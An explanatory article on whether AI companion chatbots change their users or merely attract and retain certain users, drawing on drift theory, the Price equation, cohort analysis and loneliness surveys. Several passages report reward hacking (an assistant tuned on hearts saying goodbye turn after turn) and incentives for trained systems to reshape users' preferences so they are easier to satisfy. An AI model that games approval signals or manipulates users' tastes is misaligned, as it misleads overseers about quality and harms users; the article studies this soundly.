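# Do AI companions change their users, or do certain users join and stay?

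## Companion platforms and the question of who changed

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Services such as Replika and Character.AI specialise in them, and some general-purpose assistants now fill the same role for some users. Suppose one of these services lets users approve or disapprove of each reply. In January they approve of six in ten affectionate replies they rate, and by June they approve of seven in ten. Throughout that period, the company has kept adjusting its model, partly based on those ratings.

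That rise could have happened in two ways. Months of talking to this particular model may have changed users, so that people who found endearments from a machine awkward in January liked them by June. Or each person's taste may have stayed the same while the mix of users changed. Users who disliked the affectionate tone would have left, and newcomers would have joined because they had heard about it, so the people pressing the button in June would have been fonder of endearments than those pressing it in January.

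Drift is any change in users' average behaviour or feedback, whatever its cause. Within-user change means that the same person differs between two dates, while composition change means that the average moves because different people are using the platform. Within-user change need not come from the chatbot, since people also fall in love, lose jobs and follow fashions. Model-induced change is the part of within-user change that would not have happened if the person had used a different model, or none.

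The distinction between changing users and changing who the users are predates the current companion apps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) drew it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for systems that recommend news and other content. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may change its readership by attracting readers with extreme views and alienating moderate ones. Exposure to a fake story may also make a given reader find it more believable. Either change can improve the recommender's predictions. A companion model can likewise change its user base without changing anyone's mind, by driving some kinds of user away and keeping others (model-driven departure).

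### What a companion platform is, and what it records

Legislators have had to decide what distinguishes a companion from an ordinary assistant. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a state law, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can only discuss the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship. New York's law, from earlier in 2025, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's law is slightly broader because it doesn't mention these abilities.

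California's test depends on what a system can do, so a general assistant may also meet it. For the study of drift, how people use a chatbot matters more than how a company labels it. Here, a companion platform is any service with a chatbot that the company offers, or many people use, as a friend, partner or confidant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined number of users of services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in the hundreds of millions.

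Much of what companion platforms record about their users comes from the conversations themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals Meta's engineers drew from conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb up or down, left a written comment, or asked for a new reply. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, from MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, describes a similar set and adds session length and the number of conversational turns. Platforms also record subscriptions and return visits. All of this is feedback, meaning anything the platform records as approval, but users give much of it without meaning to. If a user stops replying, for example, the record doesn't show whether they were bored or their train had arrived.

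In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, about their companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* calls for monthly figures by age group: registered users, subscribers, daily and monthly active users, and the median and upper percentiles of sessions per day, minutes per session and characters tried. It also calls for the dates of each underlying model. A company that answered in full could compare changes in usage with changes to its models. But the figures would still describe the user base as a whole, which can stay the same size even if half its members leave and newcomers replace them.

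### How feedback reaches the model

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early account of using people's behaviour to choose a chatbot's replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with an open language model fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They then trained a smaller model to score replies, using labels based on what users had done. One labelling scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. Another counted it as a failure if the user asked for a replacement, and a third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5 per cent of replies. In the standard set-up, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the scoring model ranked them, and the user saw only the highest-ranked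 one.

The chatbot's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change, but what earlier users had rewarded now determined what later users read. The company's larger aim was day-30 retention, the share of new users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. In an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, Chai described shortening this thirty-day feedback loop to about three hours.

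Meta has trained on users' expressions of affection more directly, though in a general assistant. Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart as a training signal because it was easy to interpret as positive, common enough to train on, and correlated with retention. Users whose first-day share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjustment for factors such as the number of prompts they sent on the first day.

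Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one. The team then used that estimate as one of three scores for training the assistant. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts zero, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. At each step, the assistant produced several replies and was trained towards the one with the best weighted score.

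The tuned assistants wrote more cheerfully and said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation closes, so farewells often received hearts in the training data, and the word "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent of messages in the untuned version to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily tuned one. In some conversations that version said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues class this as reward hacking, where a model raises its score through some surface feature that happens to accompany approval. The case is minor, but it shows that a habit among users can shape a model as if it were a preference. If the company retrains on the hearts that the new replies collect, the tuned model's behaviour will influence the training of the next one.

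Other teams rely less directly on feedback from ordinary users. Nie and colleagues optimized Meta's characters for engagement over fifteen versions, but their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up only to help choose replies for the training set. They judged these signals too easy to exploit for anything stronger, partly because thumbs, like hearts, cluster around the pleasantries at the end of a chat. MiniMax also relies on a dedicated annotation team, whose members chat in the live product as "proxy users".

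A company still relies on users' behaviour to judge its versions. Meta tested each update on live users and measured two averages over a week. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once, so it excludes anyone who stayed away for the whole trial. A version that put off casual users could therefore raise depth even if nobody had become keener, and the loss of those users would show up only in breadth. Nie and colleagues say that model updates did not account for all of the platform's longer-run growth in engagement.

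### Why it matters who changed

If the model changed its users, June's ratings are not independent evidence that six months of tuning made the replies better, because the tuning also helped shape the preferences of the users who gave those ratings. Krueger and colleagues recognized that any system trained on human feedback could score higher by altering people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

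A companion model can come to change its users' tastes without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that merely exists from one that the learning process can respond to. Training that scores one reply at a time ignores how the reply affects a user's taste a month later. A procedure that compares whole versions over several weeks captures that effect, and it will favour a version that makes people want more of what it offers, even if nobody notices why. Kirk and colleagues observe that AI models typically learn from approval in brief, isolated interactions, which by this reasoning gives some protection. Chai's month-long retention tests gave less protection. The incentive alone does not show that any companion model has been selected for changing its users' tastes.

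Suppose instead that the membership changed. No one's preferences have shifted, so the worry about influence no longer applies, but the model is now being fitted to a narrower group. The company mistakes seven in ten approval among the remaining users for the view of the wider public, and makes the model more affectionate. A few more lukewarm users then leave, which removes their disapproval from the data and raises the next approval figure. A platform could repeat this until it had a small, devoted membership and a model that few other people would want, with approval rising throughout.

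The remedy depends on which process is at work. A company that has been losing its critics needs to ask former users for their opinions. If it has been changing its users' tastes, it has to reconsider what it rewards, whether or not it consults former users. Both processes can happen at once, and then the useful question is how much of the rise each explains after accounting for better replies or a redesigned rating button.

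### The vocabulary of cause

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people under a different condition. If a woman joined in January and approves of every endearment in June, the counterfactual is how she would judge the same endearments had she spent those six months with a plainer model, or with none. With Y₁ as her actual approval in June and Y₀ as her counterfactual approval, the model-induced change is Y₁ − Y₀. The platform's records contain only Y₁, so every method for finding out who changed has to estimate Y₀ from other people or other times.

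The most common source of error in estimating a companion's effect on its users is a confounder, a third factor that influences the outcome and also influences, or merely accompanies, the supposed cause. Irvine and colleagues chose not to compare the raw results of chatbots tested at different times of year, because the mix of users had been changing as well as the chatbot. People's own choices often introduce confounders. This is called self-selection when the decision to join, stay, use a chatbot heavily or give ratings is related to the trait under study.

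In reverse causation, the supposed effect is really the cause. This could explain the link between hearts and retention at Meta if people gave more hearts because they already intended to use the assistant regularly.

Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start, even in traits that nobody measured. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to talk to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference, provided that dropout hasn't left the groups unbalanced.

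Without random assignment, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, in which an event outside users' control changes their exposure in a way that can stand in for randomization. Replacing the model behind a familiar character would qualify if users had no say in when the change reached them. It would qualify less well if they could manually switch back, as some of MiniMax's long-term users did after such a change, because their exposure would again depend partly on their own choices.

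Identification concerns whether the available data, together with stated assumptions, can single out one causal answer, regardless of sample size. A monthly chart of users' average approval of affection on a companion platform cannot do this. Users may have come to approve of affection more, or those who approved of it less may have left, and either could produce exactly the same line. Data from ten million more users would make the line smoother but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

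## How an average can move without anyone changing

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways a system's data can drift. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), or how common each input x is. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or the outcome y, which the system has to predict, that goes with a given x. In the news example from Krueger and colleagues, x is the type of user and y is the article that user clicks, so a changed readership is covariate shift and a changed taste within one type of reader is concept shift.

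On a companion platform, these terms match composition change and within-user change only if x identifies the same people on both dates. If a company sorted users by age and sex alone, approval of endearments could rise among young men because those who disliked them had left. P(y|x) would then change even though no young man had changed his mind. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats a change in the prompts people send to a language model as covariate shift, with the prompt as x. Such a change can come from new users, but it can also come from existing users who start asking for different things, which is within-user change.

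### A simulation with both shifts built in

Krueger and colleagues built a toy recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Two sets of numbers describe the users. Loyalty, g, determines how often each type visits, and interests, W, are how much each type likes each kind of article. Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The simulation picks a user type x at random, with loyal types more likely to come up.
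2. The recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, chooses a kind of article, ŷ, for the top of the page. The user then clicks on something according to their interests.
3. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article: g(x) becomes g(x) + α₁W(x, ŷ).
4. Interest in the top article's topic rises by a fixed amount, whether or not the user liked it: W(x, ŷ) becomes W(x, ŷ) + α₂. The simulation then rescales that type's interests to a constant overall size, so a gain for one topic is a relative loss for the others.

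The third step produces covariate shift, because types that like what they see come back more often. The fourth produces concept shift and represents the illusory truth effect, the effect of exposure on belief. The two steps reinforce each other. A type that visits more often has its interests altered more often, and a type with a stronger interest in the top article gains loyalty faster.

Krueger and colleagues measured concept shift as the cosine distance between a type's original and current interests. This distance is zero if the interests keep the same proportions, and it grows as they shift towards other topics. They measured covariate shift by comparing the current mix of user types with the original mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

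The study then compared ordinary training with population-based training, which adds a round of selection. Twenty recommenders ran side by side, each with its own copy of the same starting users. After every ten steps, the procedure replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Ordinary training adjusts a recommender to predict the current click, while selection can also favour a recommender whose earlier choices left it with an audience that is easier to predict.

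With selection, the recommenders' accuracy improved sooner than with ordinary training, the user base and users' interests both changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection increased the shifts only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, the shifts were smaller with selection than with ordinary training.

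Krueger and colleagues stress that they built both shifts into the simulation. Their rules guarantee that exposure increases interest, so the results are not evidence that real readers respond that way, let alone people who talk to companions. The results do show that a training procedure can amplify existing shifts, but this happened only when the user types were about equally common at the start and α₁ was larger than α₂. The researchers could also look up g and W at any step, whereas a real company can see only the clicks.

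### The arithmetic of leaving

Suppose a companion platform has 1,000 users and scores each one's attachment to the chatbot from 0 to 100. 700 casual users score 40 and 300 attached users score 80, so the mean is 52. Six months later, 30 per cent of the casual users and 80 per cent of the attached users remain, leaving 210 casual and 240 attached users. The mean has risen to 61.3, although nobody's score has changed.

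If every remaining user had also become 3 points more attached, the mean would be 64.3. Departures would account for 9.3 points of the rise, and increased attachment among those who stayed would account for the other 3.

In the version where nobody changed, suppose 550 newcomers join with an average score of 52. The platform has 1,000 users again, and the mean is 56.2. If the newcomers average 44.4 instead, the mean returns to its original 52. It also returns to 52 if every remaining user has gained 3 points and the newcomers average 41.9. A steady mean is therefore poor evidence that neither the mix of users nor their individual scores have changed.

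The same totals could also arise because users changed. If 45 per cent of each group had stayed and each remaining user had become 9.3 points more attached, the platform would again have 450 users and a mean of 61.3. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations only with records that link each person's scores over time.

The general formula comes from evolutionary biology, where George Price derived it around 1970 to separate natural selection from other sources of change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out the derivation. Let z be a person's score at the start, Δz the change in that score, and r their retention: 1 if they stay and 0 if they leave. Biologists put reproductive success where r stands here. With averages taken over everyone present at the start, and r̄ as the average retention:

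change in the mean = Cov(r, z) / r̄ + average of (r × Δz) / r̄

The covariance, Cov(r, z), is the average of r times z minus the product of their separate averages. In the example, average retention is 0.45 and the average of r times z is 27.6. Subtracting 0.45 × 52, or 23.4, gives a covariance of 4.2, and dividing that by 0.45 gives the 9.3 points due to departures. The second term is the average change among those who stayed, which is zero in the first version of the example and 3 in the second. If leaving is unrelated to the score, the covariance is zero, and a platform can lose half its users without changing the average score.

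*Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* describes the Price equation as exact for any closed population, but a growing platform is not closed. Building on work by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, Frank gives a simple extension that covers newcomers, meaning members with no link to the earlier population. If newcomers make up a share p of the later population, the total change is (1 − p) times the result above, plus p times the gap between the newcomers' mean and the original mean. Here p is 0.55 and the newcomers' mean equals the original mean, so the total change is 0.45 × 9.3, or about 4.2 points.

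### Why exact accounts leave the cause open

The Price equation is true by definition. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it an identity that expresses a change rather than a prediction of what will change. Even if a company perfectly separated the first six months' shift in its user average into changes within users and changes in who was using the product, it would still need some theory of its users to forecast the next six.

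Other disciplines use the same algebra. Demographers split the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to the ages of their populations and a part due to death rates at each age. Economists split wage gaps into a part due to differences in, for example, education and a part due to differences in how much education raises wages. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that these methods and the Price equation all come from the rule for how a product changes when its factors change. He argues that the split has no causal meaning until someone specifies a counterfactual, including what it holds fixed.

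The split between departures and change also depends on a convention. Suppose the attached users each gain 5 points over the six months, whether they stay or leave, and the casual users gain nothing. The mean among those who remain then rises by 12 points, to 64. The formula above attributes 9.3 points to departures and 2.7 to change, because it averages the change over the people who stayed, most of whom were attached. An alternative in Frank's 2012 paper averages the change over everyone who was there at the start, which gives 10.5 points for departures and 1.5 for change. Both splits are correct, and Frank sees no reason to commit to one in advance, but the alternative requires scores from people after they have left.

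Neither convention identifies the cause. Whether the affectionate model caused the 9.3-point rise due to departures depends on which of the same 1,000 people would have stayed with a plainer, less affectionate model. If 45 per cent of each group would have stayed, departures would have left the mean at 52, and the affectionate model caused all of that rise. If the plainer model would also have kept 30 per cent of casual users and 80 per cent of the attached, perhaps because casual users tend to drop any app within months, the affectionate model caused none of it. The platform's records would be the same in both cases. The 3-point gain among remaining users is also ambiguous, since they might have gained 3 points with the plainer model too.

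Crossing the two kinds of change with the two kinds of cause gives four cases:

| | The model caused it | It would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **The same people changed** | Months of endearments make a user fonder of them (model-induced change) | A break-up makes a user more receptive to affection from any source |
| **The mix of people changed** | An affectionate tone puts casual users off (model-driven departure) | Students with little interest in the app stop using it when term begins |

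A model can change the mix through arrivals too, if its reputation for warmth attracts people who want warmth.

When a model affects which users leave, selection is part of the model's effect on the average, not a rival explanation. Suppose a company randomly assigned users to the affectionate model or the plainer one, and the plainer one kept 45 per cent of each group. After six months, the remaining users of the affectionate model would score 9.3 points higher on average. The choice of model would have caused that difference, even though neither version had made anyone more attached. Departures can also hide changes in individual users. If an attached user's score falls from 80 to 40 and they leave before the next measurement, the platform records the loss of a user who scored 80.

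### Communities whose members and averages moved apart

An online community's overall average can fall while the averages of the groups within it rise. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than a billion comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2014, grouping users by the year of their first post. Between 2008 and 2014, the average comment became 14 per cent shorter, but comments by people who had joined in 2008 became 16 per cent longer. Each cohort from 2009 to 2013 was also writing longer comments in 2014 than in its first year. The overall average fell because later cohorts tended to write shorter comments and were much larger. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

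The rise within each cohort could still have come from people leaving, so Barbosa and colleagues divided the cohorts again by how long people stayed active. Comments grew longer in every subgroup. People who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, so departures, if anything, lowered the average.

The average number of posts per user also rose with tenure, but this was because less active users dropped out. Those who stayed for years had posted more from the beginning, and their activity then held steady or slowly declined. On the same site, then, one average rose because people changed and another because people left, and the averages alone were not enough to distinguish the two causes.

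These comparisons still don't show how each person changed over time. Barbosa and colleagues counted only users who posted in a given month, and one person can hold several accounts. Their subgroup results are also averages, though of people who stayed for similar lengths of time.

*Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009) found that Wikipedia's most committed editors did significantly more work than others from their first day. Their activity started high, dropped a little and then stayed relatively high. This counts against the idea that years on Wikipedia turn ordinary visitors into prolific editors. The site may still have influenced who stayed, and Panciera and colleagues suggest tailoring newcomers' first experience to improve retention. Similarly, a companion platform's long-term users could have been devoted from the start, while its model still affected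 which of them remained.

Political behaviour on Reddit is a closer parallel to fears about companions, because many people suspect that online platforms make their users more extreme. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) scored about 10,000 Reddit communities on a left–right scale, based on which communities shared members, and followed users' political comments over 14 years. The site polarised sharply around the 2016 US presidential election, but few individual users became more polarised. A disproportionate share of the shift came from users who were new to the site or new to discussing politics there.

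"Newly political" users are hard to classify. Some had been on Reddit for years before they began to comment on politics, so their behaviour had changed, but they were also newcomers among political commenters. Similarly, the mix of raters on a companion platform could change without any change in membership if long-standing users started rating replies for the first time.

Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly because it did little to personalise what people saw. Its members mostly found communities for themselves, so Reddit is useful for studying self-selection but a poor guide to how much a chatbot that responds to each user might change people. Evidence from chatbots is thinner. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which individual users' prompts changed over time, but less than those of the user population as a whole. Copilot is a general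 assistant rather than a companion, and people's prompts can change without their tastes or attachments changing.

Li's own argument is about another mix that can change, the requests people make. In one of her examples, 100 people ask each of two models for help with a routine email. Both models give 90 per cent of them a usable draft, but the second model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder tasks. It handles hard tasks better than the first model and routine ones equally well. Its average success rate over two rounds is still lower, at 81 per cent against 87, because many more of its second-round requests are hard. In the same way, people who liked a companion's small talk might start talking to it about bereavement. Its approval could then fall even if its users' standards and its own abilities stayed the same.

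### Tenure, date and joining date

A company can't easily use timing alone to tell apart three explanations for a change in average attachment. Attachment may grow with months of use (an effect of tenure), everyone may become fonder of chatbots as the years pass (an effect of calendar date), or people who joined at different times may have differed from the start (an effect of joining date). Because tenure is the current date minus the joining date, any two of these timing measures determine the third.

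Suppose an approval score rises by one point for each month of use, and neither the calendar date nor the joining date matters. By June, someone who joined in January has gained five points and someone who joined in March has gained three. Now suppose instead that use has no effect. Growing public approval of chatbots adds a point a month to everyone's score, but on any given date, each month's new joiners score one point lower than those who joined the month before. In June, the January joiner is again up five points. The March joiner is up three, with the same five points from public opinion minus two for joining two months later. Both accounts produce the same scores on every date, although the chatbot may be changing people in the first and has no effect on them in the second.

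This is called the age–period–cohort problem, because demographers face it with age, calendar year and year of birth. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives a general rule that also applies here. If we add any number s to each of the monthly effects of tenure and joining date, and subtract s from the monthly effect of calendar date, the predicted scores stay the same. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) describes infinitely many solutions that fit the data identically. Following the same individuals removes composition change but doesn't solve this problem, because each person's tenure and the calendar advance together.

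Analysts can get a single answer by adding an assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) describes a common one, that two neighbouring groups have the same effect. In the example, if analysts assume that January and February joiners were alike, they get the first account, in which use raises approval. If they instead assume that the first and second months of use have the same effect, they get the second account, in which use doesn't change approval. Because the assumption determines the conclusion, it needs support from outside the data.

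*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a deeper objection, that the three effects may not be separate quantities that add up. On a companion platform, they probably aren't. If a company made its model colder one spring, the change might upset people with a year of conversations behind them much more than people who had joined the week before, so the effect of the date would depend on tenure.

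Model versions help somewhat, because the problem affects only straight-line trends. Analysts can estimate sudden jumps and bends without choosing among the infinitely many solutions. If a company replaces its model for everyone overnight and approval jumps in every cohort, steady effects of tenure, date or joining date can't explain the jump. The new model is then the most likely cause, provided that nothing else happened that day and the jump occurred among people who were present both before and after. Gradual tuning between releases causes no such jump, so its effect blends into the trend.

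Cohorts also differ in which versions of the model they have used. People who joined before a release used the old model, for longer if they joined earlier, and people who joined afterwards never used it. If the old model had a lasting effect that grew with use, a graph of scores against joining date would bend at the release. News coverage of the release could also cause a bend there by changing who signed up. A staggered release is more useful, because people with the same joining date and tenure can be using different models on the same day.

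## Who joins: were users different before they started?

Comparing users on different versions of a model leaves out everyone who never signed up. Research on whether companions make people lonelier has to consider these non-users too, because they may have differed from users all along. Entry selection means that the people who join already differ, before their first conversation, from the people who don't. If lonely people are more likely to download Replika, its users will be lonelier than the public before the chatbot has had any effect on them.

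Reverse causation among existing users can produce a similar correlation. Suppose a woman who has used Replika for a year has a bad month, feels lonelier and talks to it more. That month's loneliness increased her use but had nothing to do with her decision to join. This distorts comparisons between heavy and light users, or between months when the same person used the app more or less. To deal with it, researchers need to know whether the loneliness or the use changed first. Entry selection distorts comparisons between users and non-users, and dealing with it requires measurements from before people joined.

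### The case for selection

Some people come to companion apps because of a loss. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 18 users, one of whom had lost a partner and set up a celebrity character on Character.AI whose positive outlook resembled hers. They also paraphrase a post from a Replika forum on Reddit by someone who was losing friends, living on a fixed income and wondering whether the app was worth the cost. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025) repeatedly said they turned to chatbots "when I'm alone", but this explains when people open an app better than why they first installed it.

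Even fairly weak selection can make an app's users much lonelier than non-users. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 2,000 are lonely. If one in ten of the lonely adults and one in forty of the others join a companion app, it has 400 users. Half of them are lonely, compared with 19 per cent of non-users, and a survey would find this gap even if the app had no effect. If the app relieved the loneliness of a quarter of its lonely users, 37.5 per cent of users would still be lonely, twice the rate among non-users. An app can therefore reduce loneliness and still have users who are lonelier than non-users.

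### Surveys of people who had already joined

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). All had been using Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. The survey asked about their main reason for using chatbots, their relationship with their favourite one, and how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Six more questions, on subjects such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, made up a well-being score. For an extra payment, 237 participants also shared chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

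People with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using an AI companion, which is consistent with selection. But the link was weak. A model that included network size, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had been users accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in who gave that answer. Single people were slightly less likely than others to give it, although one might expect them to be lonelier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many single people have good friends.

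The companionship users reported lower well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. After adjustment for the other factors in the model, the regression coefficient for this gap was −0.48 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The researchers found the same pattern when they identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationships (−0.32) or from the donated chats (−0.27). In the models based on survey answers, more intensive use was itself associated with higher well-being.

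Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, the gap was wider for those who used them more intensively and for those who were more willing to confide in them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on a chatbot may build a habit of avoiding people, or that unhappy people may be more likely to want a companion, to use it a lot and to have painful things to tell it. They say that their data can't establish causation. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, is less careful and reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The survey measured each person's well-being only once, so it could not show that anyone felt worse than before.

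Asking participants for their main reason is also a poor way to learn why they joined. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship, yet 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9 per cent of those who donated their chats had at least one companionship conversation. Someone who came for role-play and ended up with a "partner" looks the same in these data as someone who came looking for one.

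Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, asked 404 people, mostly Americans, why they had started using a companion chatbot and, separately, why they carried on. All had used one at least weekly for a month or more. About 12 per cent had first come for companionship, compared with 31 per cent who wanted to explore the technology and 26 per cent who wanted entertainment. These answers suggest that lonely people are a minority of newcomers to companion apps, though some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they were lonely.

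Liu and colleagues found that users who had longer chatbot sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was only 0.10, so session length could account for about 1 per cent of the variation in loneliness. Frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness. After adjustment for other factors, the coefficient for session length was 0.06 and no longer statistically significant. The coefficients were 0.36 for neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotion, and −0.32 for social network size. The full model accounted for about half the variation in loneliness. Personality usually changes slowly, so the result for neuroticism is consistent with much of the difference in loneliness among users having existed before they started using the chatbot.

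Network size is harder to interpret. If people had few friends before they joined, an analysis that ignores this will attribute their existing loneliness to the chatbot. But adjusting for network size will remove some of the harm being measured if the chatbot drew people away from their friends. In one of Zhang and colleagues' models that included network size, the companionship coefficient was −0.22 instead of −0.48. That model also left out intensity of use, so network size may not explain the whole difference. Even if it did, a single survey couldn't determine whether the difference reflected who joined or an effect of the chatbot. Liu and colleagues' adjustment for problematic use, such as losing control over time spent chatting, raises the same difficulty because long sessions may cause problematic use.

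Liu and colleagues also sorted their participants into seven profiles. Two had similarly high problematic use but very different loneliness. "Fulfilled dependent users", 18 per cent of the sample, were less lonely than average, while "lonely moderate users", 14 per cent, were among the loneliest. The profiles overlapped so much that the standard measure of separation was slightly below zero, so they work better as descriptions than as distinct types of person. Still, they show that people can depend heavily on a chatbot without being lonely.

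Both surveys included only people who had already joined. Researchers can use them to compare different kinds of users, but not to compare users with non-users or with themselves before they started. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) later surveyed Character.AI users twice, but the first time was also after they had joined.

### Following the same people for a year

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly and can include people who don't use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in twelve months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had used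 a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included advice on life decisions as well as conversation and company, so the results cover both general assistants and companion apps.

Repeated measurements let researchers separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Suppose Ana's isolation is usually 7 out of 10 and she talks to a chatbot every day, while Ben's is usually 3 and he rarely uses one. Comparing them would link chatbot use with isolation, even if Ana had always been isolated. In a within-person analysis, researchers check whether Ana's isolation rises above her usual 7 after she uses the chatbot more than usual, so the difference between her and Ben doesn't affect the result.

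The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model is a common way to do this. It divides each person's loneliness at each survey into the average for that survey, the person's lasting difference from the average, and a temporary departure, l. It divides chatbot use in the same way, with u as the temporary departure. The model then estimates two equations together:

l now = a × (l last time) + b × (u last time) + error

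u now = c × (u last time) + d × (l last time) + error

If b is positive, people tend to feel lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. If d is positive, they tend to use chatbots more than usual after feeling lonelier than usual, as reverse causation predicts. Entry selection based on a lasting trait affects neither b nor d, because it affects only the lasting differences between people. But the model doesn't remove the influence of events that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. If a friend moves away in March, a person might start talking to a chatbot in April and feel lonelier by July, even if the chatbot had no effect.

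Separating lasting differences between people from temporary changes also requires enough data. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, the software could not settle on a set of estimates for a model that does this, so the researchers relied on a simpler one that mixes the two. In the simpler model, support from a chatbot predicted lower loneliness later, but also more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Any of these links could partly reflect what the students were like all along.

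Folk and Dunn first measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the survey after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse link was not statistically significant.

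Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change it. Researchers could miss a small effect on a measure that hardly moves in four months. The single question about isolation is more sensitive, but it also picks up more random error than a scale that averages several questions. The broader measure therefore doesn't rule out harm, and the isolation question alone is weak evidence for it. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

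Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, so this is the firmer of the two findings. But it doesn't show whether lonely people were more likely to start using chatbots or whether loneliness led existing users to chat more, because the surveys measured how often people used chatbots. Someone's first conversation and a regular user's move from weekly to daily chats both count as an increase.

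### Matching joiners with people who did not join

Yuan and colleagues came closest to measuring people before they joined, using their Reddit histories. They searched the largest Replika forum for posts from January 2023 to February 2025 and found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". For each person, they collected Reddit activity from the year before and the year after that person's first post or comment in any Replika forum. They did the same for three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI. The last group had no joining date, so the researchers gave each member a random one, with the same spread over time as the real dates.

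Computer classifiers then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed things such as loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The loneliness classifier was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people and was about 90 per cent accurate in tests. It measures language, which may change because someone feels differently or because they are writing about a new subject.

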